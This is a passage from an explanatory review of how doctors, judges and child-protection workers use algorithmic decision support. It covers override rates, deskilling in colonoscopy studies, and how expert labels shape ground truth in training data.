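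Meanwhile, the vendor improved the interface, some radiologists left, and fear of liability may have made radiologists less willing to reject a flag. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to use the staggered start dates and the nearly random assignment of patients to radiologists to estimate the software's effect on accuracy and health.

Follow-up scans offer a little evidence about who was right, but only 1,375 of 35,896 patients had one within 30 days. When the radiologist had reported a clot that the model didn't flag, neither found a clot on 54% of the second scans. The first report may still have been right, because doctors usually treat such patients with blood thinners and the clot may have gone. When the radiologist had rejected the model's flag, both reported a clot on 31% of the second scans. The radiologist may have missed the clot the first time, or it may have been new. The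 percentages imply that these groups contained only about 48 and 26 patients.

Radiologists also differed widely in how often they rejected the model's flags. In the fifth year, the median radiologist rejected none, while those at the 95th percentile rejected about half. Some of this variation is probably chance. The median radiologist read about five of these scans a month, which would produce roughly seven flags a year. If every radiologist rejected flags at the same underlying rate of 16%, about three in ten of those with seven flags would reject none, and one in eleven would reject at least three. More experienced radiologists were not clearly more or less likely to agree with the model, whereas in the laboratory studies novices were the most easily misled.

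### Twice as many scans per radiologist

The average number of these scans per radiologist rose from 5.3 to 10.4 a month, while the time from ordering a scan to diagnosis stayed at just over three and a half hours. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the software made the work more efficient, but they also mention changes in staffing, which could explain much of the increase. The number of radiologists signing these reports was 309 before the software and 187 after it, though the two periods differ in length. The number of scans had also been growing for years beforehand, and more scans with fewer radiologists would raise the average even without the software.

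Five or ten scans a month are also a small part of a radiologist's job, so the increase is weak evidence about her total workload. The time from order to diagnosis includes the wait for the scan, which could hide a change in how long she spends reading it.

Reordering the queue seems to have made little difference. For the typical radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after she had opened the scan. The software mostly worked as a second opinion during the reading, so faster triage is unlikely to explain the higher numbers.

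One-year mortality was almost the same (11.7% and 11.8%), but deaths within 30 days rose from 4.3% to 5.1% of patients, too large a difference to put down to chance. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe mortality as roughly unchanged. The share of scans from emergency departments also rose, from 56% to 75%, and the pandemic began a few months after the first sites started using the software, so the increase in deaths isn't evidence that the software did harm. For the same reasons, the figures can't show that radiologists took on the extra scans safely.

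### Judges who kept their own priorities

In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began using a risk score in sentencing for nonviolent felonies, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of jail and prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges diverted fewer than half of the offenders recommended for diversion based on their scores. Judges also appeared to use the score less over time, whereas the radiologists came to follow their model more.

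The score still affected sentences. Offenders just on the low-risk side of the cutoff closely resemble those just above it, but they were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up and received sentences about 23% shorter. Across the state, shorter sentences for people with low scores and longer ones for people with high scores cancelled out. The overall incarceration rate for these offences didn't change, and there was no robust sign of less reoffending. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024), which describes a study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions, sounds more favourable. The two findings are compatible because the headline concerns only the low-risk group.

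The judges' overrides tended to favour young defendants. Young people reoffend more often, so the score rated them as high-risk, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the score raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and would have raised it by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. A judge who keeps a high-scoring 19-year-old out of prison may agree that he is likely to reoffend but still think prison is wrong for him. In the journal version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but made sentences harsher for the young.

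Judges can also follow a recommendation for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. The economist Alex Albright studied bail in Kentucky, where judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation made lenient bail decisions 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) explains that judges changed their decisions even though the risk predictions stayed the same. Albright argues that a mistake is less damaging for a judge who followed a recommendation, because if a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the algorithm recommended release.

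Judges applied this leniency unequally. An earlier version of Albright's study, summarised by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. It also found that judges in counties with larger white populations followed the recommendations more often.

### Whether judges' overrides helped

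*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) is the best attempt to measure the quality of overrides. It covers 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm was a simple points score, but it was about as accurate as a more sophisticated machine-learning model. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of its recommendations to detain one, or 18% overall.

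A judge may override an algorithm because she wants a different risk threshold or because she ranks defendants differently. Suppose the algorithm recommends releasing 84 of 100 defendants and a judge releases 74. If she jails the ten with the highest risk scores among the 84, she has overridden ten recommendations but still follows the algorithm's risk ranking, with a stricter threshold. If she jails ten people with low scores instead, she disagrees with the ranking. Angelova and colleagues wanted to test the judges' ranking, so they compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. In this example, they would ask whether the 74 defendants she released behaved better than the 74 with the lowest scores would have.

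An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random. The share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of about 15%.

The skilled and unskilled judges had similar years of experience and political affiliations, although fewer of the skilled ones had worked in law enforcement. They differed mainly in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, skilled judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford to pay, while unskilled judges put more on demographic factors such as race. Unskilled judges also overreacted to unrelated events. After they heard the case of somebody arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial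 release, their release rate for other defendants dropped by about 12 percentage points within two work periods, according to a graph in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

A score can rank defendants better than a judge does and still recommend jailing too many of them. These results therefore need not contradict the Dane County experiment, where following the score alone would have led to worse decisions than the judge's. The researchers there tested the score with its own strict threshold, which recommended cash bail far more often than the judge imposed it. Angelova and colleagues designed their comparison to remove that difference.

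Angelova and colleagues had to assume that the judges were trying only to prevent missed court dates and new crimes. This assumption is more reasonable here than in Virginia, because the law allows bail judges to consider only these two risks, while sentencing judges may also weigh blame. The results were also similar when the researchers analysed each type of misconduct separately. However, the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the skilled 10%, so a court could not simply use them to decide which judges to trust with overrides.

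### A sepsis alarm that may echo the doctor

Some models rely on information that exists only because a clinician has already become suspicious. Models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, are the standard example. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, offers hospitals a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis. When outside researchers tested it on their own hospital's patients in 2021, its AUC was only 0.63. Sánchez counts this result among the evidence of undetected model failure. Clinicians can recognise an absurd score for one patient, but Sánchez notes that routine use had not revealed the model's poor calibration across all patients.

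In a hypothetical group of 1,000 hospital patients, 70 develop sepsis. At one possible threshold, a model with an AUC of 0.63 would flag 22 of them, along with 158 patients who do not develop it. Staff would have to check 180 patients, about eight for each true case, and the model would still miss 48 cases. After several false alarms in a row, nurses have a reason to check the next flagged patient less carefully.

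Even a correct alert may come too late to be useful. A doctor who suspects sepsis will often order a blood culture, which tests the blood for bacteria, and start antibiotics. If the model uses these orders as inputs, its score will rise because the doctor already suspects sepsis. Suppose 100 patients have sepsis, and doctors have ordered cultures for 60 of them before any alert. The model then flags those 60 and ten of the remaining 40. Its measured sensitivity is 70%, but it has found only a quarter of the cases that nobody suspected yet.

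The model's scores partly reflect decisions that doctors have already made, so the two appear to agree closely in the hospital's records. An evaluator can check for this by counting only the scores from before the first culture or antibiotic order. Close agreement in the records doesn't show that doctors trust the model, because they may never have looked at the score.

An early alert that leads to successful treatment can look like a false alarm in the records, as with the prevented heart attacks, so a hospital can't tell from the AUC alone how many patients an alert helped. The 2021 figure also covers only the version in use at the time.

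### Reading an override rate

Managers often want a single number for how well their staff work with a model. The override rate is easy to calculate but also easy to misread. Even a perfect radiologist may override most flags, as in the invented CT example. A rate of 5% might mean that the model is excellent, that staff have stopped checking its output, or that each override requires a form and a talk with a supervisor.

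Opposite habits can produce the same override rate. In the pulmonary embolism study, the software recorded how often radiologists hovered over the preview of a suspected clot before signing their reports. Those who hovered least (on 8% of alerts) and those who hovered most (45%) both rejected about 19% of the flags, while those in between (26%) rejected only 9%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the radiologists who hovered least ignored the alerts and those who hovered most scrutinised them. Hovering is a crude measure of attention, but it distinguishes two groups that have the same override rate.

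Skilled and unskilled judges also overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for similar-looking defendants, so a court could not use override rates to tell which judges were good at overriding it. Override rates can also change without decisions improving. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote and returned to normal soon afterwards. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

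A high override rate sometimes goes with bad results. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, in which hiring managers who often overrode the recommendations ended up with worse hires. The researchers had to follow what happened to the hires to establish this, because the override rate doesn't measure it.

Judging overrides by their outcomes can mislead, because experts choose which cases to override. In the mid-Atlantic city, defendants whom judges released against the algorithm's advice were 14.8 percentage points more likely to miss court or be arrested than those released in line with it. The first group had high scores to begin with, so this difference does not show that the overrides were mistakes. Testing whether the judges chose well would require comparing that group with the high-scoring defendants who stayed in jail, whose outcomes are missing. Outcomes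 are also missing for everyone whom judges jailed against the algorithm's advice.

These selective labels leave a lot of room for error. Angelova and colleagues calculated that, without a way to estimate the missing outcomes, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether none or all of the jailed defendants would have misbehaved. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, they narrowed this range by using the nearly random assignment of judges to cases. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, so their cases showed how such defendants behave when released.

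A hospital can compare its radiologists' override rates fairly only if they read similar mixes of cases. If one reads mostly emergency scans and another mostly routine ones, their rates will differ even if they would treat any given scan identically. Allocating cases at random solves this problem, but some outcomes will still be missing.

### When the displayed score was wrong

The child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a machine-learning model in August 2016. Call workers decide whether to send an investigator to a family, and the model scores each call from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child will later enter foster care or be reported again. If the predicted risk of foster care is high enough, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation. Because of an accident, the county also has a second score that staff never saw, which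 ordinary records don't include.

The county later discovered that the system had been calculating some inputs incorrectly. For instance, database queries had returned zeros for families that had records. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions up to the end of 2017.

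The tool clearly influenced the workers. The share of calls they sent for investigation stayed at about 45%, but among families who should have been in the highest-risk category, it rose from 58% to 71%. Yet the workers' decisions matched the correct scores better than the scores shown on their screens. Among families with displayed scores between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher for investigation, compared with about 30% of the others. Even when the foster-care score was more than 12 points too low, a family who belonged in the highest-risk category was as likely to be investigated as one whose score was correct.

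Workers were less good at resisting scores that were too high. Across most of the range, they investigated families with inflated scores about as often as correctly scored ones. They did better at the top of the scale, where families were marked on screen for investigation unless a supervisor agreed otherwise. Workers sent 66% of the families in this category for investigation, but only 57% of those who should not have been in it. A missed case of abuse is worse than an unnecessary visit, which may be why the workers corrected low scores more readily.

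The workers may never have noticed that a score was wrong. They had heard the call and could open the county's records, where the family's history was still correct. A worker who reads about three earlier investigations will worry about a family whatever the score. The fault therefore showed that workers still used their other information, but not whether they could correct the model when the records themselves were misleading, since the recalculated score came from the same records.

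Later decisions offer some support for the workers' choices. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score understated their risk, and for 15% of the rest. However, the agency's own staff decide whether to open a case, so an opened case doesn't prove that a child was in danger.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers' access to the original records and their training were important. The workers had learned to assess calls before there was a score. Workers hired after 2016 have always had a score on the screen, and it is uncertain whether they would have caught the same errors.

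## Studies of skill after experts have worked with AI

The Allegheny County call workers who trained before 2016 could lose some of their ability to assess a family without a score (deskilling), while those hired later might never acquire it (never-skilling). People can also learn bad habits from a model's bad advice, such as no longer worrying about a kind of case that the model always scores too low. These problems may go unnoticed while the model is in use.

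### How using a model could weaken a skill

People get worse at things they stop doing. How much practice experts lose when a model is introduced depends on how their organisation uses it. A radiologist who reads every scan and then looks at the software's marks still searches each image, but one who reads only flagged scans gets little practice at recognising a normal scan.

A model can also change how people look at images. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) describes a study of colonoscopy videos in which viewers' eyes travelled a shorter distance when software marked growths on the screen. A doctor who gets used to waiting for a mark may keep waiting when the software is off, though the study did not test this.

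AI could help or hinder experts in learning from their mistakes. A doctor who dismisses a spot and later finds out that it was a tumour learns from the mistake. If software points out the tumour before she has made up her mind, she avoids the mistake but may learn less. If the software instead marks a growth that she has already looked at and passed over, she gets immediate feedback, which few colleagues have time to give.

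The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument about lost practice in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants. Engineers automate the routine work and leave a human operator to watch the system and take over if it fails. But taking over requires skill that operators used to maintain by doing the routine work. It is also harder than routine work, because something has already gone wrong. The first supervisors of an automated plant can rely on what they learned when they ran it by hand, but their successors have no such experience. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) applies the argument to organisations that switch off an AI system and assume that their staff's old abilities will return.

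The operators Bainbridge described had mostly stopped doing the task, whereas experts with decision support usually still do it. Any loss of skill should therefore be smaller and harder to detect.

### Nineteen endoscopists in Poland

Colonoscopy is the best-studied case, partly because hospitals already measure how well doctors do it. The doctor, called an endoscopist, pushes a camera to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining while pulling it back. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, or precancerous growth. Guidelines recommend a rate of at least 25%.

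*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on a study of four Polish centres that introduced detection software in late 2021. Doctors then had the software on some days and worked without it on others. The study compared unaided examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years of experience.

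Endoscopists found an adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before the software was introduced (226 of 795) and in 22.4% of unaided examinations afterwards (145 of 648). Chance is unlikely to explain the fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

A change in the patients is a more serious possibility. Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, points out that the two groups of patients differed, and that it is unclear from the paper whether all the later patients ended up in the unaided group at random. Unrecorded differences might explain the fall, but the recorded ones don't. The later group contained more men (45%, up from 38%), and men were more likely to have adenomas, so this change should have raised the detection rate. When Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and age, the estimated effect was slightly larger than in the raw figures.

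Zhou's other main objection is that the study did not report withdrawal time, the time the endoscopist spends pulling the camera back. A doctor who hurries finds fewer adenomas even if she is as good as ever at recognising them. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, who noted that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software was introduced. If those figures reflect the doctors' whole workload, they had good reason to hurry. Osmani also doubted that a doctor with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months.

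The detection rate with the software switched on might help to separate these explanations. Centrum.cz's *Lékaři po používání AI přehlíželi o 20 % více nádorů*, a Czech news report, gives it as 25.3%. If this is right, the endoscopists found adenomas less often with the software than they had without it a few months earlier. Yet in a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials that Zhou cites, the software raised detection from 36.7% to 44.7%. Something in Poland therefore seems to have lowered detection both with and without the software. Busier schedules or healthier patients would do that, but so would doctors becoming less attentive in general.

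The secondary outcomes also make the result less alarming. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be chance (p = 0.07). Advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed (0.062 and 0.063 per examination). Endoscopists found cancer in six patients before and eight afterwards. UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy* calls this reassuring for patients, since cancers and large growths are easier to see than small ones. The reassurance is weak, because with so few cancers even a large change in endoscopists' ability to find them could go unnoticed.

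UCSF CODEX also reports that the best performers declined the most. The study had too few examinations to compare individual doctors, as Zhou notes, so this probably refers to centres. The researchers told The Hospitalist that the fall was larger at centres that had started with higher detection rates. This would be expected even without deskilling, because a centre with an unusually high rate over three months has probably had some luck, and its rate will tend to fall afterwards.

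Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Yuichi Mori answered several letters about the study, including one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) that has the same title as the paper. They described the study as hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real. They did not discuss patient mix or withdrawal time. According to Centrum.cz's *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí*, Romańczyk said the team could not tell whether doctors saw less without the software or had begun to do the examination differently. The team did not test whether the decline was reversible.

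### Two studies that found no decline

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one Japanese centre for three years. Half of the examination rooms had detection software, and the centre divided patients equally between the two kinds of room. The researchers then matched patients with similar characteristics, which left 2,356 in each group. They tracked performance with a running tally, plotted as a line that bends when there is a lasting improvement or decline. Without the software, doctors whose initial detection rates were 25% or more maintained a high rate, while those who started lower showed no significant change.

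Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, report a prospective trial at three Norwegian clinics. It found no decline, unlike the study in Poland, which Mori also worked on. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Seven were inexperienced, having performed 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had performed more than 1,000. The trial counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) that she judged to be 5 millimetres or larger.

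| Examinations with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software clearly helped the inexperienced group while they had it. Afterwards their rate looks higher than at the start, but the patients in the last phase were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, both of which make polyps more likely in these data. After adjustment, the difference almost disappeared (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). Three of the seven inexperienced doctors also performed only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase, although the plan was for at least 100.

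For the experienced group, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The lower end corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to roughly 23%, so a moderate loss is still possible. But the result is evidence against a lasting decline as large as the one in the Polish study, where the adjusted odds ratio was 0.69.

### Why the results may differ

Pedersen and colleagues think timing is the main reason. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Perhaps people rely on the software while it is available and recover once it is gone. The Norwegian trial averaged results over the whole last phase, and that average could easily hide a dip that lasted only for the first 20 examinations.

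But timing can't explain the Japanese result, because those doctors also moved between rooms with and without the software. The length of that study may matter more, because doctors tend to improve over three years, which could have hidden a loss, as Pedersen and colleagues point out. If practice would have raised a doctor's rate from 30% to 35% but the software lowered it by five points, it would have stayed at 30%. A comparison group of doctors who never used the software would have revealed the loss, but none of the three studies had one.

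The studies also counted different things. Budzyń and colleagues counted adenomas of any size, while the Norwegian trial excluded everything under 5 millimetres. A doctor who had stopped noticing tiny growths would have a lower detection rate by the Polish measure but might have an unchanged rate by the Norwegian one. The number of advanced adenomas found in Poland stayed steady, which fits this explanation.

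The software had not changed the experienced Norwegian doctors' detection rate, so they may also have had little to lose. Some endoscopists found its alert sound disturbing, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the experienced ones may have been reluctant to use it. People who mostly ignore a tool are unlikely to come to depend on it. The Polish decline could still be partly real, but the Japanese and Norwegian results make it less likely that a few months with detection software cause lasting damage to an experienced doctor's skill.

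### What happens when an organisation loses its software

In these colonoscopy studies, doctors used the software for months or a few years and kept examining patients themselves. The accountants in a 2018 study by the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his colleagues had let a program do much of their work for more than a decade. The program, conventional software without machine learning, handled their company's fixed assets, such as buildings and equipment. Lenharo (2026) reports in *Is AI ruining our skills?* that once the program was gone, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Nobody had noticed the loss while the program was running.

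The study covers only one company, so it can't show how common this is, and few people would remember a procedure they had not carried out for ten years. It is still the clearest example of Bainbridge's argument in office work.

Organisations seldom record what happens after they stop using a system. Frimpong discusses Amazon's experimental recruiting tool, which scored applicants from one to five stars and learned to mark down résumés that contained the word "women's". Recruiters consulted its recommendations before Amazon abandoned the project. They might have picked up some of its biases, but no independent account shows whether they did.

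Bauer, Nofer and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support*, studied the withdrawal of a model in an online experiment with 291 members of the public. Participants made 60 choices between a risky and a safe asset, using tips from four fictitious experts. Which experts were reliable depended on a hidden state of the economy, and participants could work out the pattern from feedback after every choice. For the first 30 choices, about half of the participants also saw the prediction of a model that was right about 85% of the time, which the researchers then withdrew without warning.

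| Share of decisions that were correct | First 30 decisions | Last 30 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Had the model at first | 71.7% | 61.9% |
| Never had the model | 60.2% | 65.1% |

People who had used the model did worse without it than people who had never had it, so it had kept them from learning some of the pattern. The gap was about five percentage points in the first ten decisions after the model was removed but only about one point in the last five, so they could evidently learn the pattern once they had to. Over all 60 decisions, they did better than the other group (66.8% against 62.7%), because the gain from using the model was much larger than the later loss. On these figures, an organisation whose software fails once a year would be much better off with it than without it, unless the mistakes made during the failure are very harmful.

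While participants had the model, they became less likely over time to override it when it was wrong. Radiologists who used the blood-clot software also rejected a smaller share of its flags over time, possibly for the same reason, but nobody knew which of those flags were false.

Scepticism may have protected some participants. By chance, about 18 saw the model get its first prediction wrong. They overruled it more often after that, and once they no longer had the model, they were right 65.4% of the time, compared with 61.4% for the others who had used it. With such a small group, the difference could easily be due to chance (p was just under 0.08). The participants were also learning an invented puzzle from scratch, so the experiment concerns never-skilling and provides little evidence about experts who already know their job.

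### People who learn with a model beside them

Never-skilling is in some ways the greater worry, because somebody who never acquired a skill has nothing to recover. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues argue in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) that people acquire an ability by attempting something, failing and revising. If a tool attempts and revises the work for a learner, she gets the finished product without the practice that would have made her competent. They cite evidence that students with unrestricted access to a generative tool did better than their peers while they had it and worse without it.

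In January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published the most relevant trial among working adults. Lenharo reports that their team at Anthropic, which sells AI coding assistants, gave 52 software engineers a programming task that required learning an unfamiliar library (a set of ready-made code). All of them could search the web and read instructions, and a randomly chosen half also had an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The gap was especially wide on questions about finding errors in code, the skill an engineer needs to check an assistant's work.

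Engineers who asked the assistant for explanations did better on the quiz than those who just took its code, according to Centrum.cz. The engineers chose how to use the assistant, so this may only show that people who want to understand something ask more questions. The quiz also followed a single task, and those who scored lower might have caught up after a month of using the library.

A study of newly trained endoscopists provides evidence in the opposite direction. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had trained with detection software with three who had trained without it, using the first 1,000 examinations each doctor performed after training. None of these examinations used the software. The doctors who had trained with it found adenomas in 35.5% of examinations, against 30.3%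 for the others. They also found more sessile lesions, which are flat and easy to miss (12.5% against 7.1%), and spent about a minute longer on each examination.

These figures are less certain than the total of 6,000 examinations might suggest. Each group had only three doctors, so one unusually careful person or one good teacher could account for much of the difference, and the researchers did not assign the trainees to the software at random. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that frequent alerts taught the trainees to inspect the bowel more thoroughly. In the Norwegian trial, inexperienced doctors showed neither such a lasting benefit nor a loss.

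The two kinds of tool leave the learner with different amounts of work. Endoscopy software marks possible growths, but the trainee still has to steer the camera, search the bowel and judge whether each marked spot is really a growth. A coding assistant can write the whole program. A model that drafts a complete radiology report or child-protection assessment would be closer to the coding assistant, so the encouraging results from endoscopy may not apply to it.

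### When a lost skill matters

Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, notes in Rosenbluth's *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?* that medicine has lost many skills without harm to patients. Few doctors since the invention of the stethoscope have been able to examine a heart and lungs the way their 18th-century predecessors did. Van de Sande and colleagues make a related point about what they call skill reallocation. An endoscopist who puts less effort into spotting growths may put more into exposing hidden folds of the bowel, which the software can't do.

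Whether patients gain overall depends partly on how often the software is available. Suppose, using the figures from the randomised trials, that endoscopists find adenomas in 36.7% of examinations before they have the software and in 44.7% with it, and that regular use lowers their unaided rate by six percentage points to 30.7%. Their overall rate would still be higher than before if the software ran in more than 43% of examinations, and it would be 44% if the software ran in 95%.

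This calculation assumes that the software helps as much in practice as it did in the trials, which may not be true. The experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing, and at Zhou's own hospital the detection rate was 40.1% with the software and 41.8% without it. Where the software doesn't help, there is no benefit to offset any loss of unaided skill. Budzyń and his co-authors add that the trials may exaggerate the benefit, because doctors used to the software may have done worse than usual when assigned to the unaided group.

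An average also hides the unusual cases. The doctor's own eye matters most for growths that the software tends to miss. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, two Israeli gastroenterologists, worry in a letter published next to that of van de Sande and colleagues that doctors who look for the software's marks instead of polyps will miss lesions the software can't detect. They cite evidence that AI support does little for serrated polyps, a group that includes the flat sessile lesions. A doctor could thus get into the habit of missing the same lesions as the model. The Polish study would not have detected this because its measure left out sessile serrated lesions. The study's researchers agreed that the effect might be larger if these were counted.

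Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist in London, told Rosenbluth that AI also differs from the stethoscope because somebody has to keep checking that it still works as patients and equipment change. Bauer and colleagues note that when a model stops working, staff have to make the decisions themselves until there are enough new cases to retrain it. Their skill is therefore most valuable when the model has become unreliable, and people who have lost that skill may be the slowest to notice the problem.

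### Practice without the model

The usual proposal is to practise without the model. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of routine work or simulation with the software switched off, and want hospitals to keep separate records of each doctor's performance with and without it. Levartovsky and Kopylov propose similar sessions for trainees, along with formal tests of competence and teaching on the lesions that software handles badly. Pilots who use autopilots already receive special training to keep up their flying skills.

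None of the studies described here compared such sessions with continuous use of the software, and Mori told Lenharo that there is no established solution to deskilling. The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that the sessions would work. Its endoscopists already worked without the software on some days, and their detection rate fell on those days. If the decline was real, alternating between the two kinds of day did not prevent it. Practice might work better if doctors received feedback on what they had missed, or if it came in longer blocks, since the Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss after the software was permanently removed.

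The right remedy also depends on what has changed. Practice should help a doctor who has become worse at recognising adenomas, but it will do little for one who has started to rush. Her hospital would do better to monitor her withdrawal time. Zhou's unit already monitors both detection rates and withdrawal times. For people who trust a model too much, Bauer's result suggests showing them its mistakes early, although participants in the experiment saw early mistakes only by chance, and it did not test showing them as training.

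A trial of practice sessions would be fairly easy to run. A group of hospitals could randomly assign some endoscopists to work without the software for one week a month while the rest use it continuously, and after a year compare how well the two groups perform without it. Patients examined in the practice weeks would lose whatever benefit the software brings. Practising on recorded videos with known growths would avoid this and give immediate feedback, but it would not exercise the skill of steering the camera.

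## Fieldwork on how expert judgement becomes training data

Experts' skill also affects future models, because developers often train and test models on experts' past judgements. The labels that developers treat as correct are called the ground truth. In many data sets these labels are opinions, and several researchers have spent months in hospitals and companies watching how people form them.

### Where the labels come from

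A label is the answer that somebody attaches to a case, such as "cancer" for a mammogram. Most labels come from one of four sources:

- A definitive test, such as a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines tissue under a microscope. This is usually the best evidence about a suspected cancer.
- A later event, such as a missed court date or a cancer that appears within two years. It doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the original case, but developers have to wait for it, and the expert's decision may have changed what happened.
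- One expert's reading. This is cheap, and hospital files are full of such readings, including the mistaken ones.
- A panel's verdict. Several experts judge the same case, and the developer uses the majority view, the average or whatever they agree on after discussion.

Taking the majority label from a panel of experts removes some individual mistakes. If three radiologists are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). If all three learned the same mistaken rule in training, voting won't correct it, and their agreement makes the wrong label look more trustworthy. Panels are still common in research, as in the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues.

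### Scoring 95% against faulty labels

Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 scans, each labelled "disease" or "no disease", and 100 of the labels are wrong. The model agrees with the label on 950 scans, so the developer reports an accuracy of 95%. How often the model is really right depends on which 50 labels it disagrees with:

| The model's 50 disagreements | With wrong labels | With correct labels | Scans the model gets right |
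|---|---|---|---|
| All with correct labels | 0 | 50 | 850 (85%) |
| Spread evenly over all labels | 5 | 45 | 860 (86%) |
| All with wrong labels | 50 | 0 | 950 (95%) |

A perfect model would disagree with all 100 wrong labels and score only 90%. A developer who picked the higher-scoring model would therefore reject the perfect one for one that repeats at least 50 of the labellers' mistakes.

Models can learn such mistakes when they follow a pattern, for instance if the labellers always mistake a certain harmless shadow for pneumonia. Adding more scans labelled by the same people would only make the pattern easier to learn. The labels also distort comparisons between models and experts, since a radiologist who reads the shadow correctly is scored as wrong.

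### Five tools at one American hospital

For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf followed the radiology department of a large American hospital from January to November 2019 as it decided whether to adopt five machine-learning systems. They observed 31 evaluation meetings and conducted 22 interviews. The 23 managers they studied were physicians, and most still read scans every week.

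Only the ultrasound tool came from a commercial vendor. Research groups had built the bone-age and mammography tools, and the other two were open-source. All five had impressive published results, and the managers initially judged the tools by those results and by the qualifications of the people who had supplied the labels. They then tested each tool on the hospital's own patients, using labels from their own experts.

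| Tool | Developers' labels | Reported accuracy | Labels in the hospital's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines of brain tumours | Drawn by one of four experts, revised by a neuroradiologist | 0.79 to 0.91, depending on the part of the tumour | One senior neuroradiologist |
| Bone age from a child's hand X-ray | Average of three paediatric radiologists | 0.99 | Average of two paediatric radiologists |
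| Chest X-ray triage | Four radiologists | 0.85 to 0.97, depending on the disease | Consensus of two senior chest radiologists |
| Mammography | Biopsy results | 0.93 | Mostly one breast radiologist |
| Breast ultrasound | Biopsy, or a physician's diagnosis a year later | 0.88 | Mostly one radiologist |

Most of these figures are AUCs. Those for brain tumours measure how well the tool's outline matched the experts'.

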